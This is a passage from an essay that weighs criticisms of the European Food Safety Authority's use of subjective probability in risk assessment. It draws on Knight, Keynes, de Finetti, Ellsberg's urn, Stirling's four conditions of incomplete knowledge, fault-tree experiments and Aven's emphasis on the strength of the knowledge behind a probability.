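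The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar contrast in 1937, in a passage that Sunstein (2024) quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Keynes did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly so. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for such things: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

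In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes had been more precise about what people can and cannot know. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that he took probability to be a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and that he thought this relation often has no exact numerical value. In his view, people can sometimes say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes not even that. But he thought that many probabilities without exact values still lie between numerical limits.

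Keynes's evidence included the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who would insure almost anything. He pointed out that an underwriter who accepts a premium need only believe that the probability of loss is below some figure, without having an exact probability in mind. EFSA accepts the same kind of belief when its assessors answer "less than 5%". Keynes's doubts are therefore a much stronger objection to exact probabilities than to approximate ones, except where the evidence sets no useful limits.

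### Stirling's use of Knight and de Finetti

Stirling adopts Knight's terms "risk" and "uncertainty". Under risk, assessors have good grounds for both their list of outcomes and the probabilities. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no definitive basis for the probabilities, and Stirling writes that in this condition, in de Finetti's words, "probability does not exist". The two other conditions in Stirling's scheme, ambiguity and ignorance, concern the outcomes themselves.

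De Finetti put the phrase at the start of his *Theory of Probability* to say that probability exists only in people's minds, which he thought was as true of dice as of wars. Because he did not regard probability as a property of events, he saw no obstacle to assigning a probability to an event that happens only once. Stirling quotes the phrase as if it set a limit to the theory that EFSA relies on, when it is a slogan of that theory.

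Stirling accepts that assessors can make subjective judgements under uncertainty, but he argues that several different judgements may be equally plausible, so a report that gives only one misleads officials. This objection does not depend on the quotation.

De Finetti came close to conceding this. In a 1938 review of Keynes, he wrote that people may all agree on some comparisons of probability but differ on others. He added that, outside a strictly subjective theory, it would not be irrational to agree with Keynes that no comparison exists where people differ. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia also find a case for uncertainty within the subjectivist approach in his writing on insurance. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he admitted that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters when people sensibly disagree about a probability, as when two coherent experts read the same positive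 test and arrive at 63% and 17%.

### The reply that EFSA takes from Cooke

Benford and colleagues answer Stirling and other followers of Knight by quoting a sentence from Knight himself, which they credit the risk analyst Roger Cooke with finding. Knight wrote that one could also use the terms "objective" and "subjective" probability for risk and uncertainty respectively, because they were "already in general use with a signification akin to that proposed". EFSA uses subjective probability, which by Knight's account is another term for what he called uncertainty.

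In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) uses the same sentence against economists who cite Knight when they say that parts of climate change have no probabilities. Cooke regrets that they did not read further in Knight's book. In his view, Knightian uncertainty "simply meant subjective probability", and Knight could not measure it because he was writing before Ramsey had shown how.

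Benford and colleagues add that people who call uncertainty unquantifiable tend to hold the frequency view of probability and to think assessors must list every possibility before giving a probability for any of them. EFSA rejects both ideas. An assessor can say how likely a pest is to be established in the EU by 2030 without listing every route by which it might arrive.

Cooke quotes Knight correctly, and after his reply nobody can cite Knight as saying that people have no numerical beliefs about unique events. But the reply doesn't give assessors the knowledge that Knight thought they lacked. In the paragraph after the one Cooke quotes, Knight explains that people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases under risk but not under uncertainty. Someone who calls uncertainty "subjective probability" still doesn't know the distribution. And if, as Cooke stresses, Knight wrote before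 anyone had defined subjective probability by bets, he can hardly have meant by the term exactly what EFSA means.

### The dispute over what Knight meant

For decades most economists read Knight as saying that risk has probabilities and uncertainty has none. Once they accepted subjective probability, they could dismiss the distinction, because someone who can always state a degree of belief is never uncertain in this sense.

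LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, call this a misreading. They argue that Knight shared the modern assumption that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. An owner who has insured his firm against failure has less reason to work hard, and the owners who most want such cover are those who expect to fail. If LeRoy and Singell are right, Knight's position does not conflict with EFSA's.

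Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, agree that Knight allowed for subjective probabilities but think that insurance is only part of his point. In their reading, the manufacturer must use judgement and intuition to work out what might happen before he can ask how likely each outcome is. A homeowner and an insurer agree on what it means for a house to burn down or not. Even a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one knows that both kinds exist. A firm planning something new has no such agreed categories.

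On this reading, Knight's uncertainty is a problem about which outcomes to consider, and a probability for one well-defined outcome would not solve it. The reading fits some of Knight's passages better than others. When he says that the manufacturer has no basis for "classifying instances", he seems to mean that there are no similar cases to count, since he explains elsewhere that a highly unique situation cannot be put into a group. The problem there is the lack of evidence for a probability, not the list of outcomes.

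An essay on radical uncertainty published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, rejects LeRoy and Singell's view outright. They wrote that anyone who denies subjective probabilities must also deny that people can choose consistently among lotteries. The essay replies that Keynes and Knight did deny this, and that "Rational people do not bet on most things". For example, it calls it senseless to ask how probable it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

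The question makes sense by EFSA's standard, because people could have agreed on how to settle the bet. An epidemiologist asked in 2018 could also have given a useful upper bound. The probability was surely far below 1%, because pandemics are rare and the question names one city and one month. The essay is more convincing as a warning that people seldom have good reason to use such figures than as an argument that the figures are meaningless.

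### Having a number and acting on it

After Cooke's reply, critics can accept that an assessor could state a probability and still ask whether officials should rely on it. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Sunstein also quotes, imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000. The political scientist could give a number, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

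Knight gives EFSA some support here. He wrote that when a person faces only a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how they act. He imagined two people betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one, and the other knows only that it holds both colours. If the second person has to bet, Knight wrote, he must act as if the chances were equal. Similarly, an official who has to decide about one pesticide may have no better guide than a panel's 10% probability.

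But regulators decide about many products, so the source of the 10% matters. Suppose officials approve 200 products, each with a 10% probability of causing minor harm. If the 10% is a well-established frequency and the cases are independent, about 20 products will cause harm, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. Officials can plan for that, much as the champagne producer plans for burst bottles. If the 10% is only what the panels believed, the number could be 5 or 60, and officials would have no warning.

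As a partial remedy, Knight suggested grouping judgements by the person who makes them. An employer may never find another factory like this one, but he can see how often his manager has been right about other things. Cooke regards this as a forerunner of structured expert judgement, in which analysts measure how well experts perform and use the results to combine their probabilities. If a panel's past probabilities have matched the outcomes, officials have a reason to use its 10% estimate for a new chemical, even though the chemical is unique. Elster's political scientist would have little such record on questions a thousand years ahead.

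### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's axioms imply that someone who assigns an event a subjective probability of one third should treat it just like a one-third chance in a fair game. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not do this and do not want to.

His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor is not told. Someone draws one ball, and in the version described by Econport, a teaching site for experimental economics, a bet on the right colour pays $100. The bettor chooses first between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

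| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The problem is famous for the choices of A over B and D over C. Bet A wins on exactly 30 balls and bet D on exactly 60, whereas B and C each win on an unknown number.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so whatever she feels about money, she should prefer the bet that she thinks more likely to win. Her choice of A over B then means that

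*r* > *b*.

Her choice of D over C means that

*b* + *y* > *r* + *y*,

and subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first choice. If she puts red at one third, as the count suggests, then her first choice implies that black is less likely than one third and her second that it is more likely.

The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing under both A and B, and $100 under both C and D, so it should not affect either choice. Without yellow, choosing between C and D is the same as choosing between A and B.

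### A mistake or a reasonable response

Those who think the common choices are a mistake can point to a 1968 study by MacCrimmon, cited by Cooke, which found that business executives willingly corrected their violations of the axioms once they were aware of them. If people abandon a pattern of choice once they understand it, that pattern is a poor guide to how officials should decide.

There is also an argument that the unknown proportion need not matter. Suppose the person may bet on either black or yellow and tosses a fair coin to decide which. If the urn holds *n* black balls, her chance of winning is

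½ × *n*/90 + ½ × (60 − *n*)/90 = 30/90,

whatever *n* is. That is exactly her chance with red, so she would be wasting money if she paid extra to bet on red. Officials cannot protect themselves in this way, however. They do badly if a pesticide turns out to be harmful, and they can't toss a coin to decide whether to bet on harm or against it.

Ellsberg thought the choices were reasonable. He reported that many people make them deliberately and follow a simple rule. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst.

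For example, suppose the person's best estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and she values each bet at the average of its chance of winning under that estimate and its chance in the worst case. Bet B has a one-third chance under her estimate and no chance if there are no black balls, so she values it at one sixth, less than the one third for A. Bet C has a two-thirds chance under her estimate and a one-third chance if there are no yellow balls, so she values it at one half, less than the two thirds for D. The same rule produces both of her choices without her misunderstanding the urn.

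EFSA can accept this without giving up its claim, because it does not require exact probabilities. An assessor who knew only what Ellsberg's bettor knows could report a probability of one third for red and a range of zero to two thirds for black. The bettor's preference for red would then reflect her caution about the width of that range. Officials also need to see the range to decide how cautious to be. If the assessor reported only the midpoint for black, one third, officials who wanted to be more careful about thin evidence could not distinguish black from red.

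### How common the pattern is

Insurance professionals behave similarly. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* cites experiments by Hogarth and Kunreuther and by Cabantous in which premiums were higher when the probability of a loss was in doubt. In surveys, actuaries started from the expected loss and then raised the price. Economists call this preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion", although Stirling uses "ambiguity" for disagreement over which outcomes count.

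Insurers may have a sound reason to charge more when the odds of a loss are unknown. If an insurer underestimates the probability of a new kind of loss, it underprices every policy of that kind, and selling more policies does not cancel out the error. The higher premium may protect against this shared error rather than reflect a dislike of unknown odds in themselves.

The effect can be weaker in the laboratory than Ellsberg's example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white in an unknown mixture. They looked for the probability of red at which people were indifferent between betting on red and betting on an unknown colour. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds would still choose red when its probability was well below one third. They found that ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary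 phenomenon. Choices fitted the rival rules they tested less well than a rule that treats the unknown colours as equally likely, which is how Knight expected a man who had to bet to treat them.

Ellsberg's pattern is therefore not a universal human response to thin evidence. Its frequency could not show whether it is reasonable anyway, since most people also make elementary errors with probability. These experiments are also easier than many regulatory decisions in one important way, because bettors know which colours the urn might contain, whereas officials who approve a new technology may not know what kinds of harm it could cause.

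## Unlisted possibilities, disputed framings and ignorance

Stirling classifies the limits of knowledge by how well assessors know the outcomes and how well they know the probabilities of those outcomes. The two criteria give a matrix of four conditions, and Stirling assigns different methods to each. Knight's distinction concerns only the probabilities.

| | Assessors know the outcomes and agree on them | People dispute the outcomes or do not know them |
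|---|---|---|
| Good grounds for probabilities | Risk: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, optimising models | Ambiguity: public deliberation, focus groups, mapping each group's criteria |
| No good grounds for probabilities | Uncertainty: scenarios, intervals, sensitivity tests | Ignorance: monitoring, reversible steps, flexibility, diversity |

Under uncertainty, assessors can still work through several scenarios, or vary one assumption at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. Under ignorance, they cannot even name the outcomes, so Stirling's methods are meant to limit the damage from a surprise. Officials can watch for early signs of trouble, prefer steps they can reverse, and avoid depending on a single technology.

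Ambiguity is the least obvious of the four, because the probability may be clear. A crop that tolerates weedkiller leaves fewer weeds in the field. Farmers buy it for that reason, but conservationists object because farmland birds eat the weeds' seeds. Both sides may put the probability of fewer weeds at nearly 100% and still disagree about whether any harm has occurred.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that risk assessment, by its own definition, applies only under the first condition, because it assigns probabilities to outcomes that it takes as settled. In *Uncertainty* (2018), he adds that officials under pressure to justify their decisions suppress the other three conditions and present every environmental problem as one of risk. If he is right, a wider range will not fix the problem with EFSA's method, because much of what worries people is not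 about probability.

### Harms that were on nobody's list

Stirling's examples of ignorance include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

American chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. Thomas Midgley, who led the work, showed that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable by inhaling it in front of an audience and blowing out a candle with it. Because CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out only in 1974.

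Scientists underestimated ozone loss even after they had listed it as a possibility. In the early 1980s, models predicted that CFCs would reduce ozone by a few per cent over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of cloud particles.

British vets identified the cattle disease BSE in 1986. It had spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and nobody assessing the feed before then could have listed BSE as a risk, because the disease had not been described. In 1989 an official committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood thought it most unlikely that people would catch BSE, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. In 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of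 a new and fatal human brain disease, which went on to kill nearly 180 people in Britain.

As Stirling argues, more precise versions of the usual tests would not have revealed either danger. But ignorance explains only part of each history. By 1989 the question of whether people could catch BSE was well defined, and scientists had some relevant evidence, since people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for two centuries without apparent harm. "Most unlikely" could have meant 10% or 0.1%. With a probability range, ministers could have judged much better how far to trust the beef supply.

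In 2001 the European Environment Agency drew *Twelve late lessons* from historical cases. The first is to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk, and the second is to provide long-term monitoring and research into early warnings. The Antarctic station illustrates why such monitoring is useful. Its staff had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, so they had a record that could reveal a decline.

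### Outcomes that depend on what people will do

The sociologist Brian Wynne adds a condition that does not fit neatly into the matrix. In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Wynne (1992) called it indeterminacy. An outcome is indeterminate in his sense when it depends on what people and institutions later do, so no study could settle it in advance. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, Wynne (2019) complains that scientists forget the limited conditions under which they gained their knowledge and extrapolate far beyond them. He also complains that when officials do admit uncertainty, they assume more research of the same kind will soon control it.

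Around 1980, British farm workers and the government's pesticide advisers disagreed about the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. The advisers considered it safe if used as directed. The workers' union replied that many of its members had no proper protective clothing or washing facilities. The toxicology could have been entirely correct for the conditions it described, but those workers didn't have those conditions.

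Assessors can often turn this into an ordinary calculation. Suppose a sprayer who follows the instructions has a 1% chance of poisoning in a season, one who ignores them has a 20% chance, and the assessors expect 30% of sprayers to ignore them. For a sprayer picked at random, the probability is

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%.

An assessment that covered only correct use would have reported 1%. Wynne's criticism applies fully to such a report if officials take the 1% to cover real farms.

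The calculation is harder when people respond to the assessment itself. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, gives the example of central banks. Financial firms look for ways round each new rule, and in doing so create risks that the regulators had not analysed. Similarly, officials who read the figure of 6.7% might start a training scheme for sprayers, which would make the figure too high. EFSA's assessors can give one probability with the scheme and another without it, because officials may ask for assessments under different policy options. The assessors would still have to judge how sprayers would respond, perhaps with little evidence. Benford and colleagues point out that decision-makers can sometimes influence such factors, for instance through enforcement, and this is a good reason to report the factors separately.

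### One assessment, several conditions

Benford and colleagues accept that Stirling's four conditions exist but say that each describes a single source of uncertainty, not a whole assessment. An assessment of a new orchard pesticide might involve all four. Assessors may have plenty of data on residues in apples but only one poor study of the pesticide's effects on the liver. Officials may not have decided what counts as harm to orchard wildlife, and the pesticide may have an effect that nobody has thought to look for. It would be wasteful to discard the residue data because of the argument about wildlife.

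EFSA's assessors find out which sources of uncertainty they cannot include in their probability by trying to quantify them. Benford and colleagues note that some people call these sources "deep" uncertainties, whether assessors have failed to define or to quantify them, and that they arise mostly in novel or complex problems.

This fairly answers anyone who would label a whole technology "uncertain" and stop measuring, but it does not show that the sources of uncertainty that assessors can quantify are the ones that matter. In 1935 an assessor could have sorted the uncertainties about CFCs exactly as EFSA recommends, assigned accurate probabilities to poisoning and fire, and still missed nearly all the harm.

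### Giving a probability without a complete list

Dams, like the pest that might reach the EU by an unforeseen route, are a counterexample to Stirling's view that assessors need a complete list of possibilities. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. Someone who knows only this can estimate the probability that the next dam will fail at roughly 0.3%, without naming any cause. The figure includes causes that no engineer has yet described, because some of the past failures presumably had causes that were new at the time.

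A new food additive is harder to assess. Suppose its assessors list every pathway to harm they can think of and put the total probability of these at 1%. They suspect they have missed some, and estimate that unlisted pathways add between 0 and 10 percentage points. They would then put the probability of harm at 1–11%.

The unlisted pathways account for the entire width of that range. If the assessors spend two more years on the listed pathways and halve the probability assigned to them, the range becomes 0.5–10.5%, which is hardly an improvement. An official who would accept 5% still cannot tell whether the additive qualifies. The assessors could say that it does only if they reduced the unlisted part to 4 points, which further tests of the listed pathways would not do.

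The best evidence about the unlisted pathways is the history of similar products. Suppose 200 comparable additives have been in use for decades and 4 of them caused harm in a way that nobody had considered. That suggests a probability of about 2% for the unlisted pathways and 3% in total. If none of the 200 had caused such harm, the assessors could choose a lower figure. With a true rate of 1.5%, the chance that none of the 200 would cause such harm is 0.985^200, or about 5%, so any rate above 1.5% would be hard to believe.

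If only 10 comparable products exist and none has a known failure, the same calculation excludes only failure rates above about 26%. The first technology of its kind has no such record. Harms can also take decades to notice. CFCs were on the market for more than forty years before anyone suspected them, so a product with no known harm after twenty years may still belong among the failures. EFSA is right that assessors do not need a complete list, but for something really new, the range they can justify may be too wide for officials to use.

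### How much to reserve for what is missing

The physicist Stanley Kaplan and the engineer John Garrick addressed a similar complaint in 1981, in the first full paper of the journal *Risk Analysis*. As Derbyshire recounts, they imagined a critic who worried only about the scenarios an analyst had not thought of. They answered by adding a category for all unidentified scenarios.

Derbyshire illustrates the need for a category of unlisted possibilities with an example from Feduzi and Runde. A woman is estimating the share of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. Then she draws a yellow ball, to which she had given a probability of zero. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. She has to discard her calculation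 and start again. If she had reserved 2% for "some other colour", she could have carried on. Kaplan and Garrick admitted, however, that including their category did not settle how much probability to put in it.

Experiments suggest that people assign too little probability to unlisted possibilities. In the best-known one, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch would account for. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and all other problems.

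Two other groups of students saw trees with three branches removed. One tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other lacked the battery, fuel system and engine. The removed causes now belonged under "other". Students who saw the full tree had given 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other", so the students who saw the first shortened tree should have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14% there. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task with that tree.

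| Group | Share given to "other" | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| Students, starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, battery, fuel system and engine missing | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. This slightly understates the mechanics' sensitivity, since they moved about 40% of the missing branches' share to "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too did not adjust fully.

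In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. An EFSA panel that works from a short list of pathways may therefore underestimate the total probability of harm, even if nobody asks it about "other" pathways.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones. The results suggested that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that confusion about the branches adds to it in some trees.

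The right answers in these experiments came from the estimates of other people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiments therefore show that people are inconsistent, but they don't quite show that people underestimate real breakdowns. The participants had also all heard of flat batteries and could have remembered them with some effort. A panel cannot remember a hazard that nobody has discovered, so it may do worse than the mechanics.

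Benford and colleagues recognise the problem and tell assessors to guard against underestimating alternatives they have not spelled out. One way to do this is to split the catch-all into more specific possibilities. Derbyshire gives the example of a person who thinks she is unlikely to be late tomorrow, but gives a higher total probability when asked separately about oversleeping, traffic and meeting a friend on the way. A panel could likewise ask separately about effects on hormones, gut bacteria or the next generation. This helps only with dangers that somebody can describe in general terms.

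### Measuring surprise in place of probability

Derbyshire proposes replacing probability with a measure devised by the British economist G. L. S. Shackle. An assessor rates how surprised she would be by each outcome, say from 0 for something perfectly possible to 10 for complete astonishment. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she can give 0 to several incompatible outcomes and rate a new one without changing the rest. Probabilities must add up to 1. If the catch-all is too small to cover a new possibility, the assessor must lower the probability of scenarios she has already described, and officials may then pay too little attention to a serious one.

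This last difficulty arises when assessors divide 100% among rival outcomes, as the students did, but not in the additive example, where a newly discovered pathway rightly raises the probability of harm and lowers the probability of no harm.

Shackle's scale also loses information that officials need. An assessor might be only mildly surprised by a harm with a probability of 1%, and hardly less surprised by one with a probability of 11%. An official weighing a ban against its costs would want to know which probability applied. Assessors also can't add two degrees of surprise as they can add two bounds on a probability.

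Derbyshire concedes that a simple subjective probability for a single event may not need a list of the alternatives, but objects that it still keeps attention on what people already know. He wants analysts to imagine new scenarios, but warns that policymakers will stop taking them seriously if they go too far. Panels can follow this advice and still use probability if they first search widely for ways a product might do harm and only then judge how likely harm is.

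### When the argument behind the number is wrong

An analyst may list every pathway correctly and still make a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were interested in catastrophes to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", they give the full probability as

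P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The formula is the same as for the pesticide that might build up in soil, but the soundness of the whole argument replaces the single assumption.

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe still has only one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

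P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million. The reader's probability is a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how many papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

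One way to judge how far to trust an argument is to assess its theory, model and calculations separately. If a reader is 99% sure that the theory is adequate, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the arithmetic, the argument has a 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 93% probability of being sound. The ozone forecasts of the early 1980s failed because their models omitted the reactions on cloud particles, although the chemistry and arithmetic may have been fine. EFSA handles this kind of doubt differently. Since no model is entirely correct, Benford and colleagues ask assessors how far the model's result might be from the real value. The two approaches are much the same if assessors are willing to consider very large errors.

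Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw might just as well mean that the catastrophe is less likely than the report says. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. Another worry is that every argument might be flawed, so the correction never ends. They suggest looking for a second, independent argument. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This holds only if the arguments are really independent, because two ozone models that both left out the clouds, for example, would both have been wrong.

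The correction matters most for tiny probabilities, but it also applies to ordinary food assessments. If a panel reports a 2% chance of harm, and an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the panel's reasoning is seriously flawed and a 20% chance of harm if it is, the official's overall probability of harm is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%.

P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the reasoning is wrong, is hard to estimate because few people know what to expect in that case. Sometimes they do not need to know: if the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed about 0.1%, even if a flaw would make catastrophe certain. That may be low enough for a food additive and far too high for an experiment that might destroy the Earth. When the chance of a flaw is 10%, as it could easily be for an unfamiliar technology, the limit is more than 10%, and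 somebody has to judge what would happen if the experts were wrong.

### Whether the probability includes the unknown

EFSA's remaining reply is that all scientific advice assumes there are no important unknown unknowns. This is true, so the critics cannot avoid the problem by expressing uncertainty in words instead of numbers. When Southwood's committee called human infection most unlikely, its conclusion depended on what its members had overlooked just as much as a numerical probability would have.

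The reply is hard to reconcile with what Benford and colleagues say about lists. They tell assessors that a yes/no question needs no list of alternatives, and warn them not to underrate alternatives they have not spelled out. A panel that follows this advice will make some allowance for unlisted pathways. But they also say that overall uncertainty "cannot and does not include any information about unknown unknowns", which might lead a panel to leave those pathways out.

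Both statements can be true if they concern different things. Nobody can describe a hazard that no one has thought of, but people can know that such hazards turn up and roughly how often they have done so among similar products. Assessors have some basis for including that knowledge in their estimates, and the dam engineer's 1 in 300 already reflects it. But an official who reads "1% probability of harm" cannot tell whether the panel has allowed for unlisted pathways. In the additive example, allowing for them could raise the probability from 1% to 11%. The panel could state in one sentence of its report whether it has done so.

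The general caveat that experts may have missed something important matters much more for a microbe that nobody has released before than for a preservative with eighty years of use. EFSA leaves officials to allow for this difference, although the scientists on the panel would usually know more than the officials about how novel the microbe is and how often similar novelties have gone wrong.

### Disputes over what counts as harm

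A record of past surprises would not help with the crop that leaves fewer weeds. A panel could precisely define three possible harms from such a crop and give each a probability, perhaps 1% for illness in people who eat it, 30% for a fall in the number of farmland birds and 60% for farmers becoming dependent on one seed company. But an official could not use these figures to decide which harms to count, and their average would not answer any relevant question because each figure is for a different harm.

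As a partial remedy, Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors offer several estimates when officials haven't said exactly what they want estimated. Assessors could give one for average consumers and another for the heaviest consumers, for example, so that the officials can choose. A panel could do the same with the three harms.

EFSA's test for a well-defined question also helps to separate disputes about facts from disputes about framing. Suppose three research groups put the probability of harm from a pesticide at 1%, 4% and 30%. If they disagree about how much of the pesticide reaches the liver, a perfect study would settle the matter, and until then a panel can reasonably give a range or combine the figures. But if the third group has counted damage to bees and the others have not, a perfect study would not resolve the difference, and a panel that reported 1–30% would be presenting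 a disagreement about what to protect as a lack of data. Stirling finds that, because of such framing assumptions, equally authoritative studies of energy, chemicals and genetic modification reach radically different results.

Several of Stirling's methods for ambiguity involve members of the public and their values. These methods fall outside EFSA's remit, though it can hold public hearings, so others must decide whether to consult more widely. If officials ask only about the risk to people who eat the crop, the panel can correctly answer "1%", and the report will not mention any harm to birds, even as an unquantified uncertainty.

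## Whether a probability shows how much knowledge lies behind it

Two assessors can give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose an official asks two assessors how likely it is that the next batch of animal feed from a certain supplier will exceed the legal limit for a toxin, and both answer 50%. One has tested 200 of the supplier's batches and found 100 over the limit. The other has never heard of the supplier and does not know how common the toxin is.

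The official has to treat the two answers alike when deciding about that one batch, but new evidence changes them by different amounts. If a laboratory tests ten more batches and finds eight over the limit, the first assessor has now seen 108 bad batches out of 210 and moves only to about 51%. The second began by treating every share of bad batches, from none to all, as equally likely, and the standard formula for that starting point gives her a new probability of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%.

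This matters if the official could pay for those ten tests. Suppose a good batch is worth €1,000 and a bad one costs €1,000, so buying gains nothing on average when the probability that a batch is bad is 50%. The official could test ten batches first and buy later ones only if that probability falls below 50%. This plan gains an average of about €230 per later batch by the second assessor's reckoning, but only about €6 by the first's, because ten tests would hardly change the first assessor's probability.

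The assessors could show this difference by estimating what share of all the supplier's batches is over the limit. The first would be 95% sure that the share is between 43% and 57%, and the second that it is between 2.5% and 97.5%. But when the question is whether one new pesticide causes liver damage, there is no long run of cases and so no share to estimate. Two toxicologists who both say 50% then have no obvious second quantity they could estimate to show that one of them knows more.

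### Aven's case against EFSA's probabilities

Terje Aven, who teaches risk analysis at the University of Stavanger in Norway, thinks EFSA pays too little attention to how much knowledge lies behind a probability. In *Further reflections on EFSA's work on uncertainty in scientific assessments* (2021), he finds valuable insights in EFSA's guidance but also severe weaknesses. He calls the betting interpretation of probability unfortunate and wants EFSA to replace it, and to give more prominence to the concepts of risk and knowledge.

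In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a lecture to a conference in Berlin, Aven (2019) set out the alternative, writing every subjective probability as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given the assessor's background knowledge K. One slide shows a probability of less than one in ten million that, like the 2% for the pesticide that might build up in soil, holds only under an assumption.

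Aven objects to interpreting probability through betting because the price someone puts on a ticket reflects her values as well as her uncertainty. Aven prefers to compare her uncertainty with that of drawing a red ball from an urn, and extends the comparison to ranges, so that "at least 95%" means an urn with 95 or more red balls out of 100.

The disagreement over how to interpret probability is smaller than it sounds, because an assessor who switched from bets to draws from an urn would usually give the same number. EFSA does have an interpretation, although Aven told the conference that nobody can communicate risk without one and that EFSA's guidance lacks the scientific platform this requires. EFSA's experts do not name prices for tickets, and EFSA also suggests comparisons with coins and dice.

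The disagreement about K is more serious. Aven holds that assessors can always assign a subjective probability, whereas EFSA refuses to give one when there is no evidence. Aven would therefore accept 50% from the feed assessor who knows nothing, provided her report also described her knowledge as weak.

Aven judges the strength of knowledge by asking how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, and how well scientists understand the processes involved. Aven also asks whether experts from different schools agree and how thoroughly anyone has examined the basis for the judgement. Aven then asks what the assessors did about weak points, such as studying what would happen if an assumption failed or bringing in outsiders to look for dangers known to others but not to the panel. The assessors should also have rechecked any event they left out because it seemed too improbable.

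By Aven's test, a food can be called safe if the probabilities of the undesirable events are low enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. If a panel put the probability of harm at 0.1% from one short study, the food might meet the first condition but not the second.
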